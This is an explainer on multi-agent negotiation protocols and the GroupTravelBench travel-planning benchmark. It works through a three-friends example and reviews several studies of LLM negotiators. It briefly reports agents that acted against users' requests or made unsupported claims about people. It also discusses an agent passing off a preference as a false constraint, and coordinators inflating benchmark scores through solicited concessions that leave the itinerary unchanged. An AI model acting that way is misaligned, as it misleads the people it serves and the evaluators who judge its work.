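Each agent can make exactly one concession that leaves both of the other friends better off. Ana's agent can adopt Ben's plan, Ben's can adopt Chloe's, and Chloe's can adopt Ana's. Suppose the agents take turns making these concessions. Ana's agent adopts Ben's plan, which is worth nothing to her, and there is still no agreement. Ben's agent then adopts Chloe's plan, which is worth nothing to him. Chloe's plan now passes the test, because it gives Ana 1 point and Ben 0, at least as much as their own agents' latest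 offers would. Whatever the order, the talks end after two concessions, and the friend whose agent was due to move last gets their favourite plan.

Order also matters in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where the first proposal to pass ends the talks. If a proposal needed only two votes and each agent voted for anything better than staying at home, any of the friends' three plans would pass, so the agent that proposed first would win. The paper builds on an older protocol by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which a designated proposer opens the talks and also selects the final deal, which gives that agent an advantage from the start.

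### Seven definitions for more than two

Between two agents, a concession either helps the other side or doesn't, but among three it may help one and hurt another. Endriss compares seven definitions of a concession for such cases. Ana's switch to Ben's plan meets all seven, while switching to Chloe's plan, where she gives up less, meets only three.

| Type of concession | What the new offer must do | Ana's switch to Chloe's plan counts | Talks always end | Everyone can get stuck |
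|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Help each of the others | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto | Help at least one and hurt none of the others | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weak | Help at least one of the others | Yes | No | No |
| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Raise the lowest of the others' points | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Raise the product of the others' points | No | Yes | Only if some deals are worth zero to someone |
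| Egocentric | Be worse for the agent's own principal | Yes | Yes | No |

A negotiation is stuck when there is no agreement and no agent can make a legal concession. This happens easily when concessions must be strong, meaning that they help every other user. Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing over whether to visit the museum or the beach, and they bring a friend who likes both equally. Neither agent can make an offer that helps the friend, so neither can concede. Weak concessions have to help only one other user, so the negotiation may never end. Ana's agent could keep switching between Ben's plan and Chloe's, since each switch pleases one of them.

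Endriss's original proof that Pareto concessions can leave everyone stuck used a faulty example, and Endriss calls the question open in *Errata*. The four-person case below shows that these concessions can leave everyone stuck. Each row is the offer of one person's agent, and no other deals are possible.

| Offer | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Value to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's offer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
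| B's offer | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C's offer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| D's offer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If A's agent switches to B's or D's offer, C is worse off, and if it switches to C's offer, D is worse off. The other three agents have the same problem, because every switch they could make hurts someone besides their own user. No agent can make a Pareto concession, and none accepts another's offer.

None of the seven definitions guarantees an agreement, because an agent may always refuse to concede. The utilitarian and egocentric definitions come closest. Under either, the talks must eventually end, and until there is a deal some agent can always concede. The agents will therefore reach a deal as long as at least one of those able to concede does so in each round. Under the utilitarian definition, if there is no agreement yet, at least one person gets less from the offer with the highest group total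 than from their own agent's offer. The others together must get more from it than from that agent's offer, so the agent can concede by adopting it.

The egocentric definition has the odd consequence that a move can count as a concession even when it leaves every user worse off. For example, if Ana and Ben are the only users and Ana's agent moves from train, hotpot and museum to flight, noodles and museum, both of them lose a point.

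The definitions of a concession with the best properties are also the hardest to enforce. With two agents, each can check the other's concession against its own principal's points. With more than two, only strong concessions let the others catch every violation, since any agent that has not gained can object. Weak and Pareto concessions can also be checked if every agent honestly reports whether it has gained. But nobody can verify a rise in the sum of the others' points without seeing all of their tables, and only the agent making an egocentric concession can check it. A coordinator with everyone's tables could check all of these concessions, provided the tables are truthful.

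### Conceding by the clock

None of these rules tells an agent how quickly to lower its demands. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, let the time left decide. Their agent has a range of acceptable values for an issue such as price, from its ideal to its limit. By time *t*, it has moved a share α of the way from one to the other:

α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) · (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)

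*T* is the deadline, κ sets the opening offer, and β sets the shape of the curve. When β is below 1, the agent concedes very little until near the deadline. The paper calls this a Boulware tactic, after a General Electric executive known for refusing to move from his first offer. When β is above 1, the agent is a conceder and gives up most of the range early.

Suppose an agent is booking the friends' hotel with a target price of €60 a night, a limit of €100 and ten rounds to negotiate. With κ at zero, it offers these prices, rounded to the nearest euro.

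| Round | Firm (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Soft (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 64 | 85 |
| 5 | 61 | 80 | 95 |
| 8 | 73 | 92 | 98 |
| 9 | 84 | 96 | 99 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the hotel's agent starts at €116 and lowers its price by €4 a round, to a minimum of €80. It names its price first in each round, and an agent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. The soft buyer then pays €96 in round 6, the steady buyer €88 in round 7 and the firm buyer about €84 in round 9. But if the hotel's agent leaves after round 8, the firm buyer doesn't get a room.

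Sierra, Faratin and Jennings proved in an earlier paper, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, that two agents with such curves always reach a deal on a single issue if their ranges overlap and they have the same deadline. Both offer their limits at the deadline, so even two very stubborn agents agree. A deal is not guaranteed if their deadlines differ.

Faratin and colleagues then tested the tactics against each other in simulated price negotiations, with 200 randomly generated settings for long deadlines and 200 for short ones. Under long deadlines, steady agents did best on average, although the researchers had expected firm agents to. Firm agents got good prices when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one too often to match the steady agents' average. Under short deadlines, steady agents again did best, and conceders did better than firm agents.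 The firm agents in these tests were extremely rigid, and less extreme versions did better. The ranking also depends on the opponents, since an agent that faces mostly conceders can do well by waiting.

An agent can instead imitate the other side. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a buyer raises its offer from £10 to £12, and the seller responds by lowering its price from £25 to £23. Imitation protects an agent from conceding a lot to someone who concedes nothing. But two imitators may wait for each other forever unless they have a deadline. An agent can also combine imitation with time-based concessions, giving time more weight as the deadline approaches.

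The curves suit prices better than holiday plans, because an agent can raise a price by a euro but can't divide a museum visit into small parts. It can still apply a curve to points by gradually lowering the minimum number of points a plan needs before the agent will propose it. For Ana, that minimum would fall in only two steps, from 2 points to 1 and then to 0.

### Offers that rule something out

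An agent that receives only counteroffers has to guess why the other side keeps refusing. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternating constrained offers protocol, which lets an agent attach a reason to its offer by naming an option it will never accept. In one example, two drones watching for wildfires both want to patrol sector Sierra. The first suggests that the second take sector Tango, but the second is too low on power to climb that high. If the second says it can't take Tango, they can stop discussing that option.

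Such constraints can also show early that a deal is impossible. If Ben's agent rules out noodles and Chloe's rules out hotpot, no dinner option is left and the agents can stop negotiating. With ordinary offers, they might go through many combinations of transport and sightseeing before giving up.

The researchers ran more than a million simulated negotiations over five issues with five options each. Simple agents that could state constraints needed far fewer messages than those that could not, especially when no deal was possible, and the deals were no worse. The test favoured the new protocol because the researchers deliberately placed the constraints on the options the other side liked best. Stating a constraint helps little when the other side would never have asked for the option it rules out.

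The agents in these simulations also declared only true constraints. An agent could derive one from its own points by checking whether an option was so bad that even the best choices on every other issue could not make up for it. None of the three friends can rule out any option by this test. Even Chloe gets 1 point from Ben's plan, which includes hotpot. Unless she has an allergy, her agent would be presenting a preference as a constraint if it declared that she will not eat hotpot. The protocol cannot distinguish a preference from an allergy, and the false constraint would remove both Ana's plan and Ben's, leaving Chloe's favourite.

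### What the rules take for granted

All these rules assume that a deal keeps the same value for a principal throughout the talks. A language model has no table of points unless someone supplies one, and may read "I'd rather not have hotpot" as a mild dislike in one round and as a refusal in the next. In the talks between Ana and Ben, such a misreading would lower the museum plan's value to Ana from 2 points to 1 and the beach plan's from 1 to 0. Her risk would rise from 0.5 to 1, and Ben's agent would have to concede.

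Ordinary programs can also break the monotonic rule when values change. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes how a concession curve tied to live freight prices can produce an offer below the previous one. Taking back an offer sometimes makes sense. Endriss gives the example of perishable goods, where a buyer may be wise to offer less as the days go by.

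A model doesn't always obey the rule even when its instructions include it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM agents that bargain over prices, forbids a buyer's agent from lowering its offer and a seller's agent from raising its asking price, and it logs violations. It classes these violations as minor, but accepting a price beyond the principal's limit as critical. That ranking seems right, since a withdrawn offer may only annoy the other side, while a bad deal harms the principal.

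The designer of a classical agent also chooses how fast it concedes, whereas a language model has its own tendencies. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and models exchanged only prices, and both sides could accept any price between $225,000 and $235,000. On the study's rigidity scale, people scored about 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, scored 0.04. A user can tell such a model to "be firm" but can't set β, the parameter that controls concession speed, though a developer can have code calculate the offers.

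Zeuthen's rule also assumes that an agent's offers follow from its principal's points. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that the LLM agents it tested could work out what the other side valued, but often conceded without getting much in return. Their final deals depended more on the opening offers than on how much each issue was worth. When the researchers made the agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, individual moves looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient.

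A model may not bid honestly even when honesty is provably its best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) put two models through 30 auctions each, under rules that make it best for every bidder to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so every time, and the other only once, although its bids were usually close. The researchers also tried a task in which three parties had to divide goods fairly, but only 4.2% of the runs succeeded, too few to draw conclusions about how models behave in three-party negotiations.

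## Asking users to compromise in a travel-planning benchmark

The classical protocols govern how an agent may change its own offers. In *GroupTravelBench*, a single coordinator plans the trip for everyone and has no position of its own to give up. The travellers concede by withdrawing or changing their stated wishes when the coordinator asks.

### The coordinator's task

The benchmark contains 650 trips of two to seven days for groups of two to six people, including couples, college roommates and three-generation families. The coordinator starts with only a short request that gives the destinations, trip length and group size, plus some background such as the departure city. Each simulated traveller then sends an opening message that reveals one to three wishes. The average traveller has about 23, so the coordinator has to ask for nearly everything else.

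The designers count a conflict whenever one traveller wants something ("must" or "prefer") that another dislikes ("avoid" or "reject"). At least one conflict occurs in 77.4% of the trips, and the average trip has 7.5. Food is the most common source, with conflicts in 56% of trips, compared with 25% for transport. The average rises from 1.8 conflicts in easy tasks to 14.5 in hard ones, where every group has five or six people.

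The friends' second trip would count as having three conflicts, one over the train and two over the hotpot. Their disagreement over the museum and the beach would not count, because nobody has objected to either. The 77.4% therefore understates how much disagreement the benchmark contains.

In the group chat, the coordinator can question one traveller at a time by name, and that traveller speaks next. It also has ten tools for looking up information such as train times, ticket prices and opening hours. It has 15 to 25 rounds, depending on the difficulty, and every three to five rounds it must summarise the wishes and conflicts it has found. The conversation ends as soon as it submits a plan in the required format. The travellers can refuse a compromise during the chat, but they cannot reject the finished plan or ask for changes to it.

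### Asking Ana to give up the train

Without splitting the group, the friends' two best plans are tied at 4 points: noodles and the museum, by train or by plane. A coordinator could try to settle the matter with Ana:

1. It addresses Ana by name and explains the conflict. Ben would rather not take the train and Chloe would prefer to fly, so could Ana accept a flight? The request has to concern one specific wish.
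2. Ana's simulator agrees or refuses in ordinary language. If it agrees, it adds a line of code that gives the new content of one entry in her table. Here, the list of transport she insists on becomes empty.
3. The benchmark's software checks that the coordinator had just addressed Ana and that the entry exists. It then changes her table and deletes the line of code before the message appears in the chat. If the check fails, the simulator has to answer again, up to three times.
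4. The coordinator receives only Ana's words, perhaps "Fine, I can accept that", and has to update its own notes on her wishes.

The software keeps three tables for each traveller. The original table lists the traveller's wishes before the talks, the revised table lists them after any agreed concessions, and the third holds the coordinator's notes. The researchers score the final plan against the revised table.

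A plain "fine" after a clear question is easy to interpret, but "I suppose flying isn't the end of the world" might be consent or just grumbling. If the coordinator mistakes grumbling for consent, it stops protecting a preference the user still holds, and if it mistakes consent for refusal, it may book the train for someone who no longer insists on it.

Once Ana gives up the train, the train plan falls to 2 points and the flight plan stays at 4, so the friends should fly. But the coordinator could instead have asked Ben whether he could accept the train. If he had agreed, his "avoid" would have disappeared and the train plan would have risen to 5 points, although the trip would be the same. The choice between train and plane can therefore depend on whom the coordinator asks first.

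The procedure is also less precise than most real compromises. Ana might accept a flight but still prefer the train. The table has separate entries for "must" and "prefer", and each compromise can change only one of them. Her simulator can delete "must train" but cannot add "prefer train" in the same step, so Ana is then treated as having no preference between the train and the flight. Budgets are more flexible, since a traveller can raise a ceiling from, for example, 1,500 to 1,800 yuan.

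### Who may give way, and how often

The designers decide in advance which travellers are willing to compromise. For each type of group, they list the combinations of members who could plausibly give way, and each task uses one of those combinations. They also mark as willing any traveller who wants a form of transport that doesn't run on the route. They instruct willing travellers to "tend to agree" when the coordinator asks for a compromise, and unwilling ones to decline, politely but firmly, to give up a must or a reject. The coordinator doesn't know who is willing until it asks.

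This makes agreement depend mostly on a label and little on what the traveller gets in return. A willing Ana would tend to give up the train whether the coordinator offered her a better dinner or nothing. She also cannot reply that she will fly if the group skips the hotpot, because travellers may not suggest plans. The benchmark therefore tests whether a coordinator notices a conflict and asks someone to yield, but does little to test whether it can propose a trade that a reluctant person would accept.

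Each traveller can accept at most two compromises. After the second, the software rewrites the simulator's instructions to make the traveller unwilling to compromise for the rest of the conversation. The designers argue that without a limit, a coordinator could settle every conflict by asking the same agreeable person to yield. Refusals do not count towards the limit, but the coordinator is instructed not to raise the same conflict with the same person more than twice.

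If requests for a compromise fail, the coordinator can split the group for part of a day. Subgroups can have different sights, meals and local transport, but they must share hotels and travel between cities. Each split into *K* subgroups carries a penalty of *K* − 1 points. For example, splitting into two subgroups in the morning and three in the afternoon gives a penalty of 1 + 2 = 3 points.

The friends could not split up to settle train or plane, but they could for dinner. If Ben has his hotpot while Ana and Chloe eat noodles, he gains 2 points and the group loses 1. This raises either of the best two plans from 4 points to 5, and nobody has to give up a wish. If they also split up for the afternoon, Ben would gain 1 point for the beach and the group would lose 1, so the plan's benchmark score would not improve.

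### Simulated travellers who don't volunteer

A language model playing a traveller could easily spoil the test by being too helpful. It might list all its wishes in its first message, or drop one as soon as somebody disagreed. The designers want to measure the coordinator's skill at finding things out, so they restrict what simulators may say:

- They may not volunteer wishes. They may object without being asked only if a proposal violates a must or a reject.
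- They may not withdraw or change a wish unless the coordinator has just asked them for a compromise.
- They may not suggest plans, address other travellers or answer for them.
- They may not make polite remarks such as "sounds good" when nobody has asked them anything.

A coordinator might otherwise mistake a polite remark for a concession. The rules also make silence hard to interpret. If the coordinator proposes a restaurant that Ana would rather avoid, her simulator must stay quiet unless someone asks, because an "avoid" is too weak to justify an objection. A coordinator that assumes silence means consent will overlook most mild dislikes.

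Real travellers may not give in as easily. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulators with real users, using real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended heavily on whether the chatbot's position was correct, which made little difference to real users. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the human pattern. Huang concludes that researchers should test each simulator separately.

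The simulators in *GroupTravelBench* run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A request to give up hotpot has no correct answer, so they mostly have to rely on their written instructions. Changing the simulator can change a study's results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compares single agents with teams of agents that serve a simulated user. In one setting the two were tied, but with a different simulator the team led by 10 points. The paper also warns that simulators are more cooperative than people. If that is true of the simulated travellers in *GroupTravelBench*, coordinators would get fewer compromises from real groups than the benchmark suggests.

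### Results for nine models

The researchers tested nine models as the coordinator and ran each three times on every trip. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Compromises per trip | Utility | Fairness | Completeness | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.65 | 10.47 | 54.2 | 64% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.30 | 9.66 | 52.1 | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.38 | 8.63 | 44.9 | 30% | 12% |
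| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.30 | 7.35 | 49.0 | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 7.21 | 48.1 | 31% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.25 | 6.97 | 41.9 | 21% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 0.31 | 6.20 | 48.6 | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruct) | 0.15 | 6.12 | 41.7 | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 0.20 | 5.72 | 47.6 | 22% | 0% |

Utility is the group's total divided by the number of travellers, after any penalty for splitting. The friends' flight plan would score 4 / 3, about 1.33. Real trips score higher because they last several days and offer more chances to grant a wish. The researchers could not calculate the best possible plan for each trip, so the figures compare the models but don't measure how far any of them was from the best plan.

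Completeness is the share of the travellers' wishes, after concessions, that the coordinator recorded correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 64%, and no other model recorded more than 31%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the simulators have the same developer, which may have helped it interpret their phrasing, but the researchers did not test this.

A plan is valid if it passes nine practical checks, and at most 12% of any model's plans passed them all. Most of the errors were unrelated to disagreements. The most common was leaving out transport between two places in the same city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, or more than 20 times per run. The low validity scores are therefore weak evidence about how well the models handle conflicts.

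Fairness is the lowest traveller's score divided by the highest, times 100. It fell from about 75 in pairs to about 35 in groups of six. The designers conclude that models can accumulate points by pleasing a vocal majority but fail to share them out among many people. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself. Suppose a planner ignores fairness, and individual scores are spread evenly between 5 and 15 points whatever the group size. A pair will typically score about 8.3 and 11.7, for a fairness of 71. In a group of six, the lowest and highest scores will typically be about 6.4 and 13.6, for a fairness of 47. Larger groups also tend to take longer trips to more cities, so group size is not the only difference.

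Completeness, which does not have this statistical problem, also fell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 76% of the wishes in pairs but 57% in groups of six, while the other models dropped to about 25%.

### Why there were so few compromises

On average across four of the models, 67% of trips had no accepted compromise and only 2% had two or more, so very few travellers can have reached the cap of two.

The researchers offer two explanations. Models may be poor at identifying and resolving conflicts, often making plans without addressing obvious disagreements. They may also know too few of the travellers' wishes to detect the conflicts.

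A rough calculation can test the second explanation. The coordinator can notice a conflict only if it has information about both sides. If it has 31% of all wishes, and the gaps are random, it has both sides of about 10% of conflicts, or fewer than one of the 7.5 in an average trip. Incomplete information alone could therefore account for most of the missing compromises in models like GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 64% of wishes, would have both sides of about 41% of conflicts, or three per trip, but it obtained only 0.65 compromises, so something else must have limited it.

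Running out of rounds probably didn't cause either shortfall. Even the easy tasks allowed 15 rounds, and GPT-5.1, which used the most, averaged 8.9 per trip. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.1 preferred gathering information to resolving conflicts, but it recorded fewer than half as many wishes as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which averaged 7.3 rounds.

Another possible explanation is that the coordinator's instructions suggest asking for a compromise when the scoring rules leave the right trade-off unclear. If four people want museums and one would mildly rather avoid them, the points already favour a museum, and the coordinator can book one without consulting anybody because travellers cannot reject the plan. The count also leaves out requests that travellers refused, so a coordinator that asked several unwilling people would appear not to have asked.

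### Whether compromise improved the plans

DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained the most compromises and the highest utility. Across all nine models, compromises and utility correlate at about 0.8. Without DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correlation is about 0.65, though that is based on only eight models. The researchers attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's higher utility to its "aggressive strategy" of seeking more compromises and using tools more.

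They did not test this by running a model with compromise switched off, but their own figures give reason to doubt it. Qwen3.6-Max and the thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B obtained almost the same number of compromises, between 0.30 and 0.31 per trip, yet their utilities were 9.66, 7.35 and 6.20. That spread is nearly three quarters of the gap between the best and worst of all nine models.

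The scoring rules also limit how much compromise can have contributed to the utility gap between models. A concession that changes one wish can raise that traveller's score for a given plan by at most 2 points, which adds at most 1 point to the average utility of a pair and less to that of a larger group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained 0.39 more compromises per trip than GPT-5.1. If each changed one wish, the extra compromises can directly account for at most 0.39 of the 3.26-point gap between the two models. A concession might also have led the coordinator to a better plan, but the coordinator could have chosen that plan without asking.

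DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had information on roughly twice as many wishes as GPT-5.1 and made 34 tool calls per trip, compared with 12 for GPT-5.1. Either difference could explain more of its lead than the compromises do. The researchers report a correlation of about 0.85 between tool calls and utility and take it as confirmation that looking things up drives plan quality. That figure covers eight of the nine models. It excludes the instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which made 30 calls per trip and had the second-lowest utility. Including that model lowers the correlation to about 0.6.

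Models that obtained more compromises did not clearly produce fairer plans, either. Qwen3.5-Plus obtained the second-most compromises but scored lower on fairness than the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which obtained about half as many. To find out what compromise contributes, researchers would have to run the same model on the same trips with and without compromise, and score both sets of plans against the original tables.

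The results date from May 2026, and nobody appears to have published any for newer models by early December.

### A separate agent for each traveller

*AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) gives each traveller their own agent. Three agents take turns proposing one-day tours, and a majority vote decides whether a proposal replaces the current plan. The meeting ends when all three declare themselves satisfied in succession. The system has no cap and keeps no record of concessions.

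In one experiment, Kikuta ran 50 meetings with matching preferences and 50 in which at least one participant had to give something up. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The average meeting took 10 turns when preferences matched and 26 when they conflicted. Another language model rated how satisfied each participant would be with the tour, and the share of participants rated 4 or lower out of 10 rose from 0.7% to 11.3% with conflicting preferences. In one meeting, the other two agents repeatedly rejected proposals from an agent called Elena. When one of them urged her to finish, she accepted a plan that she later rated 3 out of 10. The meeting counts as a consensus, although Elena had given up. In another meeting, after one agent's proposal had failed twice, a second agent proposed a plan that included the first agent's wishes.

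When preferences clashed, the agent that spoke first had fewer of its proposals accepted than the other agents did. Later speakers could use the reactions to earlier proposals. Going first was an advantage in the voting games described earlier, but not here, because the talks continued after a proposal had passed.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents directly with a coordinator. The researchers built 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The coordinator did better in all four settings. Its job was easier than that of the coordinator in *GroupTravelBench*, because in most scenarios it received everyone's requests at the start and did not have to ask for them.

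The group orders and bookings are most similar to the friends' trip. For example, 4 to 16 users shared a food order with a spending limit or split the cost of a holiday home. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less. Across four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the coordinator's final order or booking respected the request about twice as often as those made by teams of agents that could message one another.

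The separate agents often failed because one of them placed the order too early. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, because messages could arrive while the agent was still working. The order met the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the agent received it in time, and in 19% to 36% when it did not.

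Agents also interfered with one another. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing a dish the user had asked for. In more than half of the runs with the two Claude models, agents made claims about people that their information did not support. The researchers did not establish that either behaviour caused the poorer results.

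In the clinic experiment, an urgent patient needed an appointment on a full calendar, which meant moving somebody else's. This was a harder test for the coordinator because in half the scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several phone calls. With GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator succeeded in 93% of those scenarios and the team of separate agents in 57%. When each caller gave all the facts at once, the figures were 97% and 93%. Dividing the information among several agents seems to have caused much of the team's drop in success.

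Separate agents sometimes did better than the coordinator once the researchers changed the rules. In the clinic, the success rate of Claude Opus 5's team rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when the agents were told not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending a call. For the shared computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when the researchers added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable work first.

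The researchers reran group orders in which the Claude teams had ignored the request. Trying again fixed 46% of the failed orders with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5, and letting only a lead agent place the order worked no better. Blocking the purchase until the buying agent had read all its messages fixed 73% with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. In a November post about the study, Paliskara and colleagues note that several people's agents can already add to one group order on the delivery service DoorDash. If the three friends used separate agents to book their trip, a similar block would keep one agent from paying for the flights before it had read that Chloe had agreed to take the train.

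## What a cap on concessions does to the deal

*GroupTravelBench* caps each traveller at two compromises. The cap doesn't limit how much a traveller gives up in each compromise or determine whom the coordinator asks first. There is also no separate limit on the group's total, so Ana, Ben and Chloe could make six compromises between them.

### What the cap counts

Each compromise changes one entry in a traveller's table, but some entries are worth more points than others. Chloe's mild preference for flying is one entry, worth 1 point. All the dishes a traveller must eat in a city also form one entry, which averages 2.2 dishes worth 2 points each. The simulators are instructed to keep any dish the coordinator did not ask about, but the software does not check this, so one faulty reply could remove every dish. Raising a budget ceiling uses up one compromise whether the increase is 300 yuan or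 3,000.

Minor requests can therefore use up the allowance before the coordinator reaches an important one. Suppose the coordinator asks Chloe to give up the flight and then to accept a simpler hotel. If she agrees to both, her simulator will then refuse to compromise on the hotpot, the only subject on which two of the friends' strong wishes clash. The coordinator could avoid this by starting with the most serious conflict, but its instructions do not mention the cap, so it has no reason to ration its requests.

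The allowance grows with the group, but the number of conflicts grows faster. A pair can make up to four compromises, and the average easy trip has 1.8 conflicts. A group of six can make up to twelve, and the average hard trip has 14.5. The group might still settle every conflict within the cap, because one compromise can end several. For example, if Ben gave up hotpot, both of the friends' conflicts over dinner would end.

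A cap on points would more closely reflect how much each friend gives up. If each friend could give up at most 2 points, Chloe could yield on the hotpot or on two mild wishes, but not both. The cap would depend on friends assigning tiers honestly, though, since anyone who called a mild dislike a "reject" would reach the limit sooner.

In the benchmark, a cap cannot rule out any plan, because the travellers have no right to reject one. The coordinator can serve Chloe hotpot whether or not she has agreed to it, and the cap only affects how many points the plan loses as a result.

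Caps matter more when separate agents can refuse a deal. In the talks over the friends' three favourite plans, agreement took two concessions, each by a different agent. A cap of one concession per agent would have allowed that deal, while a cap of one for the whole group would have kept everyone at home. A cap can also strengthen an agent's position. If the others know that an agent has no concessions left, they have to yield instead. An agent might therefore benefit from using its concessions early, on matters its principal hardly cares about.

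### Whom the coordinator asks

Before anyone compromises, the friends' two best plans are tied at 4 points. Both include noodles and the museum, but one goes by train and the other by plane. Withdrawing a single wish can change which plan has the highest total.

| Wish withdrawn | Best plan afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe: reject hotpot | Hotpot and museum, by train or plane | 5 |
| Ben: avoid train | Train, noodles, museum | 5 |
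| Ana: must train | Flight, noodles, museum | 4 |
| Chloe: prefer flight | Train, noodles, museum | 4 |
| Ana: avoid hotpot | Museum, with either dinner and either transport | 4 |
| Chloe: must museum | Noodles, with either transport and either afternoon | 2 |

Withdrawing any of the other three wishes leaves the original tie in place.

Only withdrawing a dislike can raise a plan's score, because the plan then stops losing points for it. Withdrawing a must or a prefer removes points that some plan could have earned. To get a high score, a coordinator should therefore ask Chloe to withdraw her dislike of the hotpot or Ben to withdraw his dislike of the train, rather than ask Ana to withdraw her must.

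Those choices are worse when judged by the friends' original wishes. The two hotpot plans were worth only 3 points in total. The plan with the train, noodles and museum was worth 4, but it left Ben worse off than if he had stayed at home. The flight plan was also worth 4 and left nobody worse off. Yet the coordinator scores lower for asking Ana and choosing that plan than for making either of the other two requests.

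The order in which the coordinator asks for withdrawals matters because coordinators stop early. In the benchmark, nearly every trip with an accepted compromise had only one. If the coordinator asked for every withdrawal in the table and everyone agreed, the same wishes would be gone whatever the order.

The result also depends on how the software records a compromise. Under the coordinator's instructions, agreeing to a compromise removes the wish. But in the benchmark's worked example, the coordinator asks a traveller to accept high-speed rail, and the reply puts high-speed rail on that traveller's must list. If Ana's "must train" became "must flight" in the same way, the flight plan would give her 2 more points and its total would rise to 6. Asking Ana would then lead to a higher score than any request in the table.

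Language models that control the agenda do not always use that control well, even for their own side. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represented three groups. One representative publicly requested a plan, then another chose the single plan to put to a vote. Unless all three approved it, each group received a fallback payoff. Two of the four possible plans were better than the fallback for every group. The first representative requested one of them in all 60 games, but the second put one to a vote in only six.

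In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first, who was the proposer, offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so the proposer's own group received 41 points when it could have had 51. In another version of the 60 games, the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, and the number of deals that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31. That is still only about as many as a proposer would get by picking one of the four plans at random. A coordinator could make a similar count from the travellers' tables before deciding whom to ask.

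### One plan, two scores

Suppose the coordinator chooses the train, hotpot and the museum, then asks each friend to give up the one dislike that conflicts with this plan. Ana stops avoiding hotpot, Ben stops avoiding the train and Chloe stops rejecting hotpot.

| Table used | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest score ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Revised | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 67% |

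The total more than doubles, and the plan goes from very unequal to fairly equal by the benchmark's fairness measure. The friends still take the same train to the same restaurant and the same museum. Each friend has made only one compromise, so even a cap of one would have allowed this.

The revised tables can also rank the wrong plan first. The friends could take the train, visit the museum together and split up for dinner, with hotpot for Ben and noodles for the other two. By their original wishes, this plan is worth 3 points to Ana, 1 to Ben and 2 to Chloe. After the 1-point penalty for splitting the group, the total is 5, compared with 3 for the plan with hotpot for everyone. In the revised tables, which leave out the three dislikes, the plan with hotpot for everyone scores higher, by 7 points to 6.

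In the published results, this effect is small, because even DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained less than one compromise per trip. A more persuasive coordinator could gain much more. If every traveller withdrew two rejects that counted against the plan, average utility would rise by 4 points, more than the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.1, with no change to the itinerary.

There is a reasonable case for using the revised tables anyway. Friends often agree to things they would not have chosen, and someone who accepts hotpot for Ben's sake may not feel she has lost anything. If Chloe freely agrees, it seems wrong to score the coordinator no higher than one that booked the restaurant without asking her, as a score based only on the original tables would.

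This defence depends on why the user agrees. If Chloe's simulator agrees, it does so because its instructions tell it to, not because Ben badly wants hotpot. Its agreement shows that the coordinator asked, but is little evidence of whether she now minds the dinner. A real person's consent counts for more, but even if Chloe agrees to hotpot and so has no grounds for complaint, she may still dislike eating it.

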